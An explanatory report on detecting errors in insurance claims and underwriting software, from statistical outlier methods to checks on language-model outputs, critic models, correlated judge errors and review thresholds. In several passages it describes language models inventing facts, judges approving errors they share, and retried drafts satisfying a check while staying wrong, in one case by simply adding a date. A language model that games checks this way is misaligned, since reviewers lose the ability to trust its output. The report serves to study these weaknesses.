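The same distance from typical claims can have different causes. A reviewer who opens the file might find that someone typed the wrong model year, that the photographs show a different car, or that an old car was simply in a bad crash and the remaining question is whether to repair it or write it off.

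With more variables, the calculation uses the table of all their variances and correlations. Adding variables can hide a real abnormality. For ten variables, the 99.9% cut-off is 29.6. If the insurer adds eight unrelated, ordinary details to the invented claim, they contribute about 8 on average, which brings the total to 28, and the claim passes because it is below the cut-off.

The method also depends on past cases forming a single oval cloud around the average. If an insurer covers city flats and farmhouses, its cases form two separate clouds, and a garbled record that falls between them may get a small distance because it is close to the overall average. Curved relationships between variables also make the distance less reliable, and past outliers distort the means and correlations just as they distort the standard deviation.

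### Isolation forests

An isolation forest needs no average and no bell curve. It relies on the fact that a case unlike the others is easy to separate from them:

1. Take a random sample of past cases, for example 256.
2. Pick one variable at random and a random value within its range, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until the cases stand alone.
4. Build many such trees and count how many splits a given case needs on average.

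A $90,000 repair will usually stand alone after a few splits. A typical repair has close neighbours on every side and needs many more. Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Strategic Decision Support*, give the score as:

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n))

Here E[h] is the average number of splits, and c(n) adjusts for the sample size n. Cases that score near 1 are likely anomalies. For a sample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2, so a case scores 0.76 if it needs four splits, about 0.5 if it needs ten, and 0.36 if it needs fifteen.

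Some software gives lower scores to more abnormal cases. *A Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Framework in Life Insurance Contracts* (Groll, Khanna and Zeldin, 2024) describes scores from −1 to 1, where negative values mark anomalies. An insurer that copies a threshold from one tool to another could therefore flag its most ordinary claims.

The method works if anomalies are few and different from other cases. *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of mental healthcare billing, notes that it can struggle with more complex patterns because each split uses only one variable. In the invented claim, a split on repair cost leaves the case among other expensive repairs, and a split on car value leaves it among other cheap cars. Isolating it takes a series of splits on both variables, so its score will probably rise, but less sharply than its Mahalanobis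 distance.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. The encoder compresses a case with, say, 50 variables into ten numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the 50 variables from those ten. Training adjusts the network to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the average squared difference between the original and the copy. Ten numbers can't hold everything, so the network keeps the patterns that help with most cases. A case that departs from these patterns is rebuilt less accurately, and its reconstruction error serves as its outlier score.

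The invented claim can be followed through the simplest autoencoder, which takes two variables, compresses them into one number and uses only straight-line relations. Because the variables are positively correlated, the most useful single number to keep is the sum of their z values. For the expensive repair to the expensive car, the sum is 4, and the decoder correctly rebuilds 2 and 2. For the expensive repair to the cheap car, the sum is 0, so the decoder rebuilds an average repair to an average car, and the squared errors add up to 8.

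The errors also show whether each value is above or below its reconstruction. The repair cost is 2 standard deviations above and the car value is 2 below, so a reviewer can start with the invoice and the valuation instead of rereading the whole file. Real networks handle curved relations and dozens of variables, but a reviewer can use their errors in a similar way.

A network with too wide a bottleneck can copy almost anything, including errors, while one with too narrow a bottleneck rebuilds even normal cases badly. Without labelled errors, the insurer cannot easily tell which network is best, so Groll and colleagues train three networks of different sizes and average their reconstruction errors. The training data must also be mostly correct, because the network learns to reproduce whatever is common in them.

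### An autoencoder compared with ten experts

Verboven and colleagues examined both an anomaly detector and the people who would judge its flags. Their data came from a European human resources company, so the study bears on insurance only by analogy. One dataset covered 128,820 employees with five variables each, and the other covered 1,864 employers with eleven.

Ten of the company's experts labelled 49 employee records and 40 employer records as normal, outlying or undecided. Fourteen records appeared twice, and at least one expert labelled each of them differently the second time. The experts gave a repeated record the same label 71% of the time for employees and 60% for employers, compared with about 50% for random labelling. They rated the employer task as easier, although they were less consistent at it. Fourteen records is a small sample, but the result suggests that one experienced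 adjuster's agreement may be an unreliable test of a detector.

The researchers then combined the ten opinions by majority vote. The autoencoder agreed with the plain majority on 54% to 62% of records, depending on how many it counted as outliers. When the researchers gave more weight to experts who had found the task easier, agreement rose to between 77% and 79%. The isolation forest agreed with the weighted vote on 69% to 72% of records. For a third method, the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, agreement ranged from 64% to 79%. These figures measure agreement with the majority, which may have been wrong.

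In two other tests, the bad records were known in advance. In one, the methods had to find 89 employee records that a data fault had corrupted. In the other, four experts altered ten ordinary employer records until they were implausible or impossible. The table shows the share of bad records that each method placed among its highest scores.

| Method | Corrupted records in top 5% | Corrupted records in top 15% | Altered records in top 5% | Altered records in top 15% |
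|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 62% | 85% | 50% | 80% |
| Isolation forest | 61% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Local outlier factor | 0% | 11% | 60% | 100% |

The autoencoder had the best average across the two tests, but at the 15% cut-off another method beat it in each. The local outlier factor went from nearly useless to perfect when the kind of fault changed. An insurer therefore has to test a method on the faults it worries about, rather than rely on the method's reputation.

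Reviewers would also still have a lot to read. The top 5% of the employee data is about 6,440 records, and 55 of the 89 corrupted ones were among them, or one in 117. Random selection would have found about one in 1,450, so the detector made the search twelve times as productive. Most of the flagged records were not among the corrupted ones, though some of them may have been odd for different reasons.

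The autoencoder's feedback on individual variables was fairly accurate. It ranked the faulty variable or variables highest in 85% of the corrupted records and in seven of the ten altered ones, and it got the direction of the deviation right every time. For the other three altered records, a reviewer who trusted the ranking would have checked the wrong variable first.

In a two-hour session, the experts objected to none of the autoencoder's results. Verboven and colleagues count this as a sign that people and model work well together. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the same experts had often disagreed with themselves, and automation bias may have kept them from objecting (experiments on outlier warnings have tested how strong this bias is). The session's one solid result was exposing the data fault. But this also means that the fault the autoencoder later had to find had already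 surfaced while people were studying its output.

### Tests on insurance data

Insurance data raise the same workload problem. Groll and colleagues hid four invented anomalies in each of two public health insurance datasets and counted how many records each method flagged.

| Method | Flagged out of 990 | Planted cases found | Flagged out of 24,010 | Planted cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 14 | 3 | 395 | 2 |
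| Isolation forest | 342 | 4 | 1,974 | 4 |
| Autoencoders | 224 | 4 | 705 | 4 |
| Variational autoencoders | 512 | 4 | 548 | 4 |

The nearest-neighbour method scores a case by its average distance to the cases most like it. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder whose bottleneck holds a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. On the small dataset, it flagged more than half of all records, too many to help a reviewer. HDBSCAN, which groups cases into dense clusters, did best on that dataset. It flagged 22 records, including all four planted cases, but had not finished processing the larger dataset after five hours.

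Groll and colleagues conclude that autoencoders outperform the classical methods, but the comparison was not quite even because they rescaled the variables only for the autoencoders. On unscaled data, a difference of a few thousand in the premium outweighs any difference in age, which puts distance-based methods at a disadvantage. Scale doesn't affect an isolation forest, which was the only classical method to find all four planted cases in the larger dataset. Each dataset had only four planted cases, so one lucky hit also changes a method's score by a quarter.

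Real claims give better evidence. *Detecting insurance fraud using supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (Debener, Heinke and Kriebel, 2023) used an insurer's own claims and a field experiment to test which methods found new frauds. Isolation forests succeeded, and so did supervised models, even with few labelled frauds. The two approaches relied on different information, so the researchers recommend using both.

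In *Explainable unsupervised anomaly detection for healthcare insurance data* (2025), De Meulemeester, De Smet and colleagues tested a range of detectors at Belgium's largest health insurance fund, which processes over 400 million expenditure records a year. The software flags doctors and other care providers rather than single claims. In-house experts first cut hundreds of possible variables down to 66. For each flagged provider, a technique called SHAP divides the outlier score among the variables, so investigators can see which ones raised it. The system revealed an unusual trend among general practitioners that the fund had not known about. Investigators still had to determine whether a pattern came from fraud, error, waste or legitimate care, because billing data alone often could not show this.

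Detectors can also check stored records before any decision depends on them. Zeldin, Gaweda and Ivanitckii (2026), in *AI‑supported anomaly detection in insurance*, suggest running a group of ten autoencoders over an insurer's data before the data are moved from an old system to a new one. This check could catch a wrong date before it reaches an adjuster.

### What a high hit rate can hide

An insurer that judges a detector only by how many flagged cases are worth reviewing may overlook that it finds mostly one type of anomaly. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) shows this problem in company accounts, where an auditor, like a claims reviewer, can read only a small part of a long list. In a ledger of about 280,000 entries with five types of planted anomaly, an autoencoder and two related methods each placed an average of 98 anomalies in their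 top 100. But at least 95.8 of those were of a single type, entries in an account that nobody had used before. A nearest-neighbour detector found only a third as many anomalies but covered several types.

Gronewald and colleagues propose a measure that divides the reviewer's time equally among the types and gives no credit for hits beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five sufficiently common types, at most 20 hits of each type count, so a list full of one type scores little more than a fifth. The nearest-neighbour detector scored higher on this measure, with at least 0.284 against at most 0.226.

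Feeding the results of reviews back into the model helped it find more anomalies, but mostly of the types it was already finding. On a separate public ledger with eight types of anomaly, feedback raised the yield from 40.0 to 68.3 hits per 100 reviews, while the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

Insurers face the same loop in fraud work. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) notes that an insurer observes fraud only in the claims it has investigated, and suggests that always investigating the highest-scoring claims may not be the best strategy. In *Insurance Fraud and Isolation Forests*, Debener, Heinke and Kriebel (2021) warn that supervised models can fit too closely to the existing detection system's results and miss new kinds of fraud. Reviewers should therefore also check some unflagged files each week.

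### Errors too common to stand out

A more basic limit of all the case-level methods is that they flag what is rare, but software errors are often common because the software makes the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise.

Suppose an image model underestimates every repair to a make of car with new headlamps by $400, and the insurer receives 300 such claims among 10,000 a month. The customers lose $120,000 a month. Each estimate is only 0.4 standard deviations too low, so the standard-deviation rule doesn't flag it, and the Mahalanobis distance barely changes. The 300 claims are also hard for an isolation forest to separate because they are close together. If the insurer retrains its autoencoder on recent months, the autoencoder learns to reproduce the low estimates.

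Comparing outputs with those for similar cases can miss wrong decisions and flag correct ones. If software wrongly refuses every claim for a certain treatment, each refusal looks normal because it matches the others. If an adjuster then correctly pays one of these claims, the detector flags the payment for review as an outlier.

The more robust median doesn't help once an error affects more than half of the group. If most doctors in one of the Albanian centres shared a wasteful habit, the centre's median would reflect it, and none of them would stand out for it.

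An insurer can detect such errors from averages, but only if it calculates them for the right groups of claims. The headlamp error lowers the average estimate across all 10,000 claims by $12, which nobody would notice because chance alone moves that average by about $10 from month to month. Among the 300 claims for that make, the average falls by $400, while chance would move it by about $58.

The insurer can't break its totals down by every variable at once. With 40 makes of car, 50 states and 10 types of damage, it would have 20,000 groups for its 10,000 claims, and most would be empty. Someone who knows the trade has to guess which divisions matter. An appraiser, for example, is likely to hear about a new headlamp design before a statistician does.

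Slow changes are easy to miss. If the denial rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, each week looks much like the one before, but in a year the rate goes from 8% to more than 13%. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period would catch the increase.

Comparing current outputs with those from a reference period won't reveal an error present since the system's first day, because the reference period contains the same error. To find it, the insurer needs evidence from outside the system, such as garages' final invoices or a random sample of cases that a reviewer decides without seeing the software's answer.

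### Customers with few comparable cases

Anomaly detectors miss common errors but flag unusual customers. A patient with a rare illness has few near neighbours in the data, so her distance from them is large. An isolation forest separates her within a few splits. An autoencoder uses the limited capacity of its bottleneck to represent common illnesses, so it reconstructs her record poorly. These methods can flag her claim even when nothing is wrong with it, and the same is true for the owner of the thatched house.

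If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims come from such customers, and the detector flags 40% of these but only 2% of the rest, it flags 40 claims from the unusual customers and 198 from everyone else. The unusual customers then file 1% of the claims but receive 17% of the flags. Even if the software got ten of their 100 claims wrong, at least 30 of the 40 flagged claims would be delayed even though the software had decided them correctly.

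How much harm a delay does depends on what the claim is for. A driver may manage for two weeks with a dented door. The owner of the thatched house has a leaking roof, and the repair grows every week while the insurer looks for someone who can price thatch. The owner may also have to pay for a hotel. The patient may miss a dose. Someone who applies for life insurance with an unusual medical history may have no cover while her file waits for review. Customers with a lasting condition face the delay every month, because the same drug triggers the same flag unless the insurer records that a reviewer has already cleared it.

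The insurer bears much less of this. It keeps the money in the meantime and loses mainly staff time and, as *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* mentions, some customer satisfaction.

These customers have the most to gain from a competent person's judgment because the model has the least evidence about them, so flagging them less often is not clearly an improvement. A better aim is to keep the review and shorten the wait. The insurer can pay the undisputed part of a claim at once, or pay in full and check afterwards, and it can send claims for rare illnesses straight to someone who knows those illnesses. The number of cases flagged depends on the threshold, which conformal methods can set with some statistical guarantees.

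Fairer comparison groups also help. Thomo and colleagues point out that a doctor's high reimbursement figure may reflect older patients or more chronic disease, so they treat a high score only as a reason to read the file. Narrower groups are fairer but soon become too small to show what is normal, and an insurer may have no comparison group at all for a very rare illness. Thomo and colleagues also warn that doctors may prescribe too little if a payer treats high figures alone as suspect. A patient with an expensive illness could then lose treatment without a claim being flagged, because her doctor never submits one.

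## Checking the output of language models in underwriting and claims

The generative AI tools that extract facts from documents or assist underwriters run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely continuations of their input. With a fraud model, the insurer can check whether the fixed set of numbers it takes and the score it returns are in their usual range. A language model instead takes letters, reports and notes and returns a paragraph with reasons. If it misreads an ordinary letter and recommends an ordinary-looking refusal, statistical outlier methods would find little unusual.

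Suppose the driver from the junction accident writes in her statement: "I used to deliver food with this car, but I stopped in March." The accident happened in June, and her policy excludes business use. A language model summarizes the statement as "policyholder uses the car for food deliveries" and recommends refusing to pay the $1,900, citing the correct policy clause. Insurers do refuse claims for this reason, and the recommendation is well written, so an adjuster in a hurry may not open the statement.

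Errors also build up over the steps of a claim. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 car, property and health cases based on real claim materials. The models made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%.

Other errors come from general knowledge that doesn't apply to the insurer. *Building the benchmark* (2025), by Snorkel AI, which sells data for developing AI, describes a test using an invented insurer with its own guidelines and thousands of fictional applicants. The best OpenAI models recommended products that weren't in the guidelines 15% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. This mistake is hard to notice because other insurers do sell such products.

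*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) found similar fabrications among 13 leading models, even though the models had tools for looking up the facts. Performance also dropped by 20% when a model had to succeed in every one of several attempts at the same task. A model that answers a question correctly once in a trial may therefore answer the same question incorrectly later.

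A language model can output a confidence score, but that score is also generated text, so an insurer has to test it like any other output. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, a project funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that experts agreed with more than 95% of the values the model scored above 0.85, and with about 85% of those it scored between 0.70 and 0.85. But the test covered only 20 invented claims, with documents written by a language model. Real files contain scanning errors, odd abbreviations and gaps, so the same score could correspond to a different rate of expert agreement.

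### Format checks and fixed rules

Software first runs the check that takes the least effort, comparing the output with a schema, a list of required fields and permitted values. In the system that Lieberthal and colleagues built, the model must choose an injury's severity from a short list, and the software checks that the predicted final cost of a claim is not below the cost already incurred. Unreadable output should go to a person. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way so that a garbled answer never becomes an acceptance or a rejection.

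A format check would not help the driver, because "refuse" is a permitted value and business use is a permitted reason.

Next come fixed rules, which the insurer can write in ordinary code so that no language model has to interpret them. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, describe a prototype for commercial underwriting in which a failed rule blocks the later steps:

1. A small language model on the insurer's own computer extracts facts from the application.
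2. The same model scores the property or vehicles, the drivers and the business. A larger model in the cloud combines the scores without receiving names or documents.
3. Code applies the hard rules, such as a limit on a driver's major violations. The small model judges softer warnings, such as an ageing fleet.
4. If the application passes, the cloud model looks for gaps in cover and proposes a price range.
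5. If it fails, it goes to an underwriter and the pricing step never runs. If the check produces conflicting results, the software repeats it once with fuller instructions, then escalates the case to a person.

One test case was a courier firm with three vans, whose main driver had a drunk-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident. Given a single prompt, the cloud model missed the violations, which appeared in free text, and quoted a premium of $5,200. A version that checked the rules only at the end caught the violations after it had priced the policy. The prototype stopped the case before pricing.

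The table shows how many of 20 cases each design decided correctly.

| Type of case | Failed rules block pricing | Single prompt | Rules checked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward approval | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Soft warning | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Hard-rule violation | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Low confidence, needs a person | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All cases | 70% | 75% | 30% |

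The prototype did worse overall than the single prompt and took an average of 269 seconds per case instead of 6. Singh and Bhowmick attribute the gap to the small local model, which made the softer judgments. The test used only 20 synthetic cases, one expert set the correct answers, and the external databases were stand-ins that returned random data.

The argument for hard rules in code doesn't depend on this sample, though. If the code receives a count of three violations and the limit is lower, it will block the application every time. But it can't detect an error in the count, which a language model supplied. In the driver's case, the code would correctly apply a rule against business use to a false fact.

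### Comparing the output with the file

Reviewers therefore have to compare the output with the documents behind it. Lieberthal and colleagues make this easier by processing each document separately. For every value, the model must give a reason, a source and a confidence score. A later step combines the values and gives more weight to recent and authoritative documents. A settlement note has a weight of 1.0, for example, and a phone transcript 0.45. This weighting is sensible when an early phone call understated an injury, but it could also let an error in a settlement note outweigh a correct statement from the customer.

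Two pharmacists rated the results for the 20 claims on ten measures, from 1 to 5, and their averages were 4.01 and 4.22. These ratings reflect the pharmacists' judgment of quality, not the percentage of extracted facts that were right. The pharmacists differed by at least two points on 38 of the 200 ratings. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. Many of the differences concerned borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major, which may have no clear correct answer.

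Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document, which catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. In the driver's case, the model could quote "deliver food with this car", and the software would find exactly those words in her statement. Showing an adjuster the whole sentence next to the model's conclusion would work better, because the adjuster would then see "used to" and "stopped in March". Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions".

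A harder task is to notice that the file lacks a fact the decision depends on. Richardson and colleagues tested this with 635 synthetic small-business applications and a synthetic 143-page underwriting guidebook. In one example, a shop sells groceries and the guidebook limits the grocery area, but no document gives the size of the shop's grocery area. The correct decision is to refer the application to a person.

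Of the 127 applications of this kind, a single model, GPT-5.2, handled 56.7% correctly and got about 55 wrong. A staged version, with separate steps for finding missing facts, searching outside data and checking the reasoning, handled 84.3% correctly and got about 20 wrong. Giving the model relevant passages from the guidebook did not help (53.5%). The staged version was also better at cases that required combining several facts (78.0% against 70.1%), but slightly worse at spotting violations stated outright (81.9% against 84.3%).

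### A second model that criticizes the first

A critic is a language model instructed to find faults in another model's draft. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) tested one on 500 commercial underwriting cases. One model drafts a recommendation to bind (issue the policy), decline or refer. The critic checks each stated fact against the application, looks for breaches of the guidelines and tries at least one hypothetical scenario. The first model then revises its draft once, and an underwriter makes the decision. The output format has no field that could issue a policy. Both models were Claude Sonnet 4.5.

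| Measure | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations, all cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct recommendations, 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Correct recommendations, 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Cases with unsupported statements | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Contradictions noticed in a separate test | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
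| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first model recommended the standard rate. The second model, the critic, flagged the contradiction, and the revised draft made the policy conditional on resolving it. In another case, both models missed a special rule triggered by a daycare centre on the premises.

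The critic caught 87% of genuine problems, and the revision fixed 91% of what the critic flagged. If both rates apply to the same problems, the revision leaves about 21 of every 100 genuine problems unfixed. About one in eight of the critic's flags was a false alarm.

The cases came from a Snorkel AI dataset, apparently the one with the invented insurer. Experienced underwriters agreed on the correct answers, but Roy and Singh say the results should be read as upper bounds until someone tests the system on real submissions. The paper's 100% accuracy for manual work is true by definition because the underwriters' decisions served as the answer key, so it doesn't show that an underwriter working alone makes no mistakes.

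The experiment also does not show why the critic helped. The version with a critic had an extra chance to examine every case, and Roy and Singh did not test a version in which the first model reread its own draft. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the second reading rather than the adversarial instructions.

### Retries, then a person

Roy and Singh's system allows only one automated correction, as does Singh and Bhowmick's. More attempts would cost more and would also make a faulty draft more likely to get through. Suppose a check wrongly passes 20% of faulty drafts, and the model keeps producing faulty drafts for a difficult case. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that a faulty draft gets through is 20% with one attempt, 36% with two and 67% with five. Software that retries until a draft passes will often produce one that satisfies the check but is still wrong.

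Feedback can make this worse. If the software rejects the draft refusal to the driver because it gives no date for the business use, the model may simply add "June" to its next draft.

After the permitted retry, the case should go to a person. In Singh and Bhowmick's prototype, the underwriter receives the broken rule, the evidence and a recommended action. The prototype also defers cases below a set confidence score to an underwriter. The insurer should also pass on the critic's objections and the rejected draft, because the revised recommendation alone may hide that the software reached two different answers. How the reviewer should use this material depends on how the insurer sets up the review.

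### Whether two models make the same mistakes

Replacing the reviewer altogether with the second model would be much cheaper. Whether this is safe depends largely on how often both models get the same case wrong.

If two models each wrongly decide 10% of 10,000 claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 100 claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will be wrong on about 290. An insurer that assumed independence would expect the second model to catch 900 of the first model's 1,000 errors, but the model would catch only about 710.

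The 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They studied ten language models acting as judges of other systems' output and found this average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for correlated observations gives the same result:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

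Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Adding more critics therefore brings quickly diminishing returns.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying the critic from another vendor should therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve.

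In the same study, a model that graded others marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake itself. It therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Checking a model's output with a different type of model may not catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study could not determine whether shared training, overly literal reading or unclear criteria caused the overlap.

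None of these three studies measured insurance decisions. In the closest test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings were correlated in that test too.

These findings fit what Roy and Singh observed. A critic can catch an invented burglar alarm by searching the application for it, even if the same model invented the alarm. It is less likely to help when both roles misunderstand a rule in the same way, as may have happened with the daycare centre. This suggests using a critic to remove factual slips before a person reviews the case, rather than to replace that person. A refusal that two models agree on is still solely automated under the GDPR if no person examines it.

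An insurer can use its own files to measure how much the models' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For claims, experienced adjusters could decide a few hundred closed cases without seeing either model's answer. The insurer could then compare their decisions with the models' answers, mainly to count the cases both models got wrong.

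### Evidence from live insurance work

None of these tests shows how a language model and its checks perform when real customers' claims depend on them. The studies by Roy and Singh, Singh and Bhowmick, Lieberthal and colleagues, and Richardson and colleagues used curated or synthetic cases. *InsClaimBench* uses real claim materials, which makes it closer to practice, but it is still a test set with known answers.

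In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used millions of historical warranty claims to train a model to read the description of a problem and recommend a corrective action to an adjuster. They assessed its output with human ratings and automated measures of similarity in meaning. Their work shows that a model can learn from an insurer's real records. But a model that closely matches past decisions may repeat past mistakes, and a test on old claims doesn't show how adjusters will respond to its recommendations on new ones.

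The same gap affects the claimed time savings. Roy and Singh report that underwriters spent 5 to 10 minutes reviewing each recommendation, compared with about two hours for a fully manual case. The reported 96% accuracy is for recommendations before that review, so it doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors an underwriter would catch in ten minutes, or how many correct recommendations she would change.

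An insurer can start to fill this gap by running the system on incoming files while adjusters decide them without seeing its output. The trial needs to be large. If 4% of the recommendations are wrong, 500 files will contain about 20 errors, which is too few to show how the system treats, say, injury claims from customers who write in a second language.

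## Setting the threshold and sharing out the cases

An outlier score, a critic's objection or a low confidence score gives an insurer a reason to doubt a decision, but the insurer must still decide how much doubt is enough to send the case to a person. Raising this threshold reduces the time reviewers spend confirming sound decisions, but it also lets more wrong decisions go out without review.

### The automated share and the errors in it

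Moving the threshold changes both the share of cases that are automated and the error rate among them. If the scores predict errors reasonably well, the lowest-scoring cases contain few errors, so the error rate among automated cases falls as the insurer sends more cases to human reviewers.

Suppose the insurer with 200 errors among its 10,000 monthly claims flags 800 claims for human review, and these contain 120 of the errors. A random 800 would contain about 16. The automated share is 92%, and the 9,200 automated claims contain the other 80 errors, an error rate of 0.9%.

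The simplest rule for choosing a threshold compares two costs. The system flags a case if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review:

p × L > R

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and R is the cost of a review. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) derives the same rule for court cases: automate a decision if its chance of being wrong is no greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

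If a review takes 15 minutes and an adjuster's time costs $60 an hour, R is $15. With a loss of $1,900, the threshold is 15/1,900, or 0.8%. But the average claim at this insurer has a 2% chance of being wrong, which is above the threshold. Because the rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, it could send them a large part of all claims.

### What is left after review

At 15 minutes each, the 800 flagged claims take 200 hours. Suppose the reviewers correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly overturn 3% of the sound ones. (Experiments on real reviewers come later.) The remaining errors are:

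- 80 that the system did not flag
- 36 that it flagged but the reviewers left uncorrected, which is 30% of 120
- about 20 that the reviewers introduced, which is 3% of the 680 sound decisions.

That makes about 136, a fall of roughly a third, even though the system had flagged 60% of the errors. The general formula is:

errors left = E − cK + w(F − K)

The software makes E errors. The system flags F cases for review, of which K are errors. Reviewers correct a share c of those errors and wrongly overturn a share w of the sound decisions they review, which leaves E − cK + w(F − K) errors. In this example, that is 200 − 84 + 20 = 136.

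The result depends heavily on w, because w applies to 680 cases while c applies to only 120. If reviewers wrongly overturned 10% of sound decisions instead of 3%, they would introduce 68 errors and leave 184 in total. At a little over 12%, the insurer would pay for 200 hours of work and have as many errors as before.

Lowering the threshold does not always help either. In the table, the reviewers' two rates stay fixed and only the number of claims the system flags changes.

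| Claims flagged | Errors among them | Automated share | Error rate among automated claims | Review hours | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.0% | 0 | 200 |
| 400 | 85 | 96% | 1.2% | 100 | 150 |
| 800 | 120 | 92% | 0.9% | 200 | 136 |
| 1,600 | 145 | 84% | 0.7% | 400 | 142 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0% | none automated | 2,500 | 354 |

Going from 800 flags to 1,600 sends 25 more errors to reviewers, who correct 17 or 18 of them but introduce about 23 new ones. If they reviewed every claim, the insurer would end up with far more errors than if they reviewed none. Real reviewers may overturn decisions on ordinary claims less often than on odd-looking ones, so the last row probably overstates the errors. Still, an insurer can't assume that having a person check every claim is the safe choice.

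A better flagging rule therefore includes the reviewers' mistakes:

p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × M + R

M is the loss from an error the reviewer introduces. If L and M are both $1,900, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 5.2%, not 0.8%.

L and M differ when the insurer separates denials from payments. Suppose that a wrongful denial of treatment does $19,000 of harm, most of it to the patient, and a wrongful payment costs $1,900. A proposed denial is then worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong exceeds about 0.5%. For a proposed payment, the threshold is 31%, because a reviewer who mistakenly refuses a valid payment does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment. This supports the German and American practice of reserving denials for a person, but only if the insurer counts the patient's loss. An insurer that counted only its own money would put the cost of a wrongful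 denial near zero, and its system would never flag a proposed denial for review.

### Conformal prediction

All these rules need p to match the actual rate of errors, and often it doesn't. A model may give each of 1,000 claims a 5% chance of error, and 120 may turn out to be wrong instead of the expected 50. Saka found that a standard formula for combining evidence could make a language model's probabilities less accurate while hardly changing how it ranked cases. For one model, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.46.

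Conformal prediction doesn't take the model's probabilities at face value. It uses past cases with known answers to measure how far off they tend to be. For claims that the insurer should either pay or refuse, the procedure is:

1. Set aside past claims that played no part in training the model and whose correct answer the insurer has established, for example 999 of them.
2. For each claim, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The result is the calibration score, which is high where the model favoured the wrong answer.
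3. Sort the scores and choose an error allowance, written α. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of claims. With 999 claims and an allowance of 10%, it is the 900th smallest score. This is the quantile. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new claim, calculate the same score for each possible answer and keep the answers that score 0.70 or less. These are the answers to which the model gives at least 30%.
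5. If exactly one answer remains, the system acts on it. If both or neither remain, it defers to a person.

If the model gives 85% to "pay" and 15% to "refuse", only "pay" remains and the system pays the claim. If it gives 55% and 45%, both remain and an adjuster gets the file.

The method guarantees that the remaining answers include the correct one with a probability of at least 90%. This requires that the new claim comes from the same source as the 999 old ones and that their order carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model will leave both answers in place more often and so create more work for reviewers.

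The 90% is an average over all claims, so the method can fail badly on a rare kind of claim. If the insurer owes nothing on 5% of its claims, the remaining answers could exclude the correct one in every such case and still include it for just over 90% of all claims, provided they include it for 95% of the others.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) observed this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, which tested the method on 15 public datasets, including card fraud, loan defaults and hospital readmissions but no insurance claims. With a 90% target, the answers the method had not ruled out included the correct one for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. For failures of a truck component, the figure fell below 1% with some models. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class of case raised the average for rare cases to 92.2%. An insurer would calibrate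 separately on claims it owed and claims it did not, and would need enough of each. Singh and colleagues recommend special methods for classes with fewer than 50 calibration cases.

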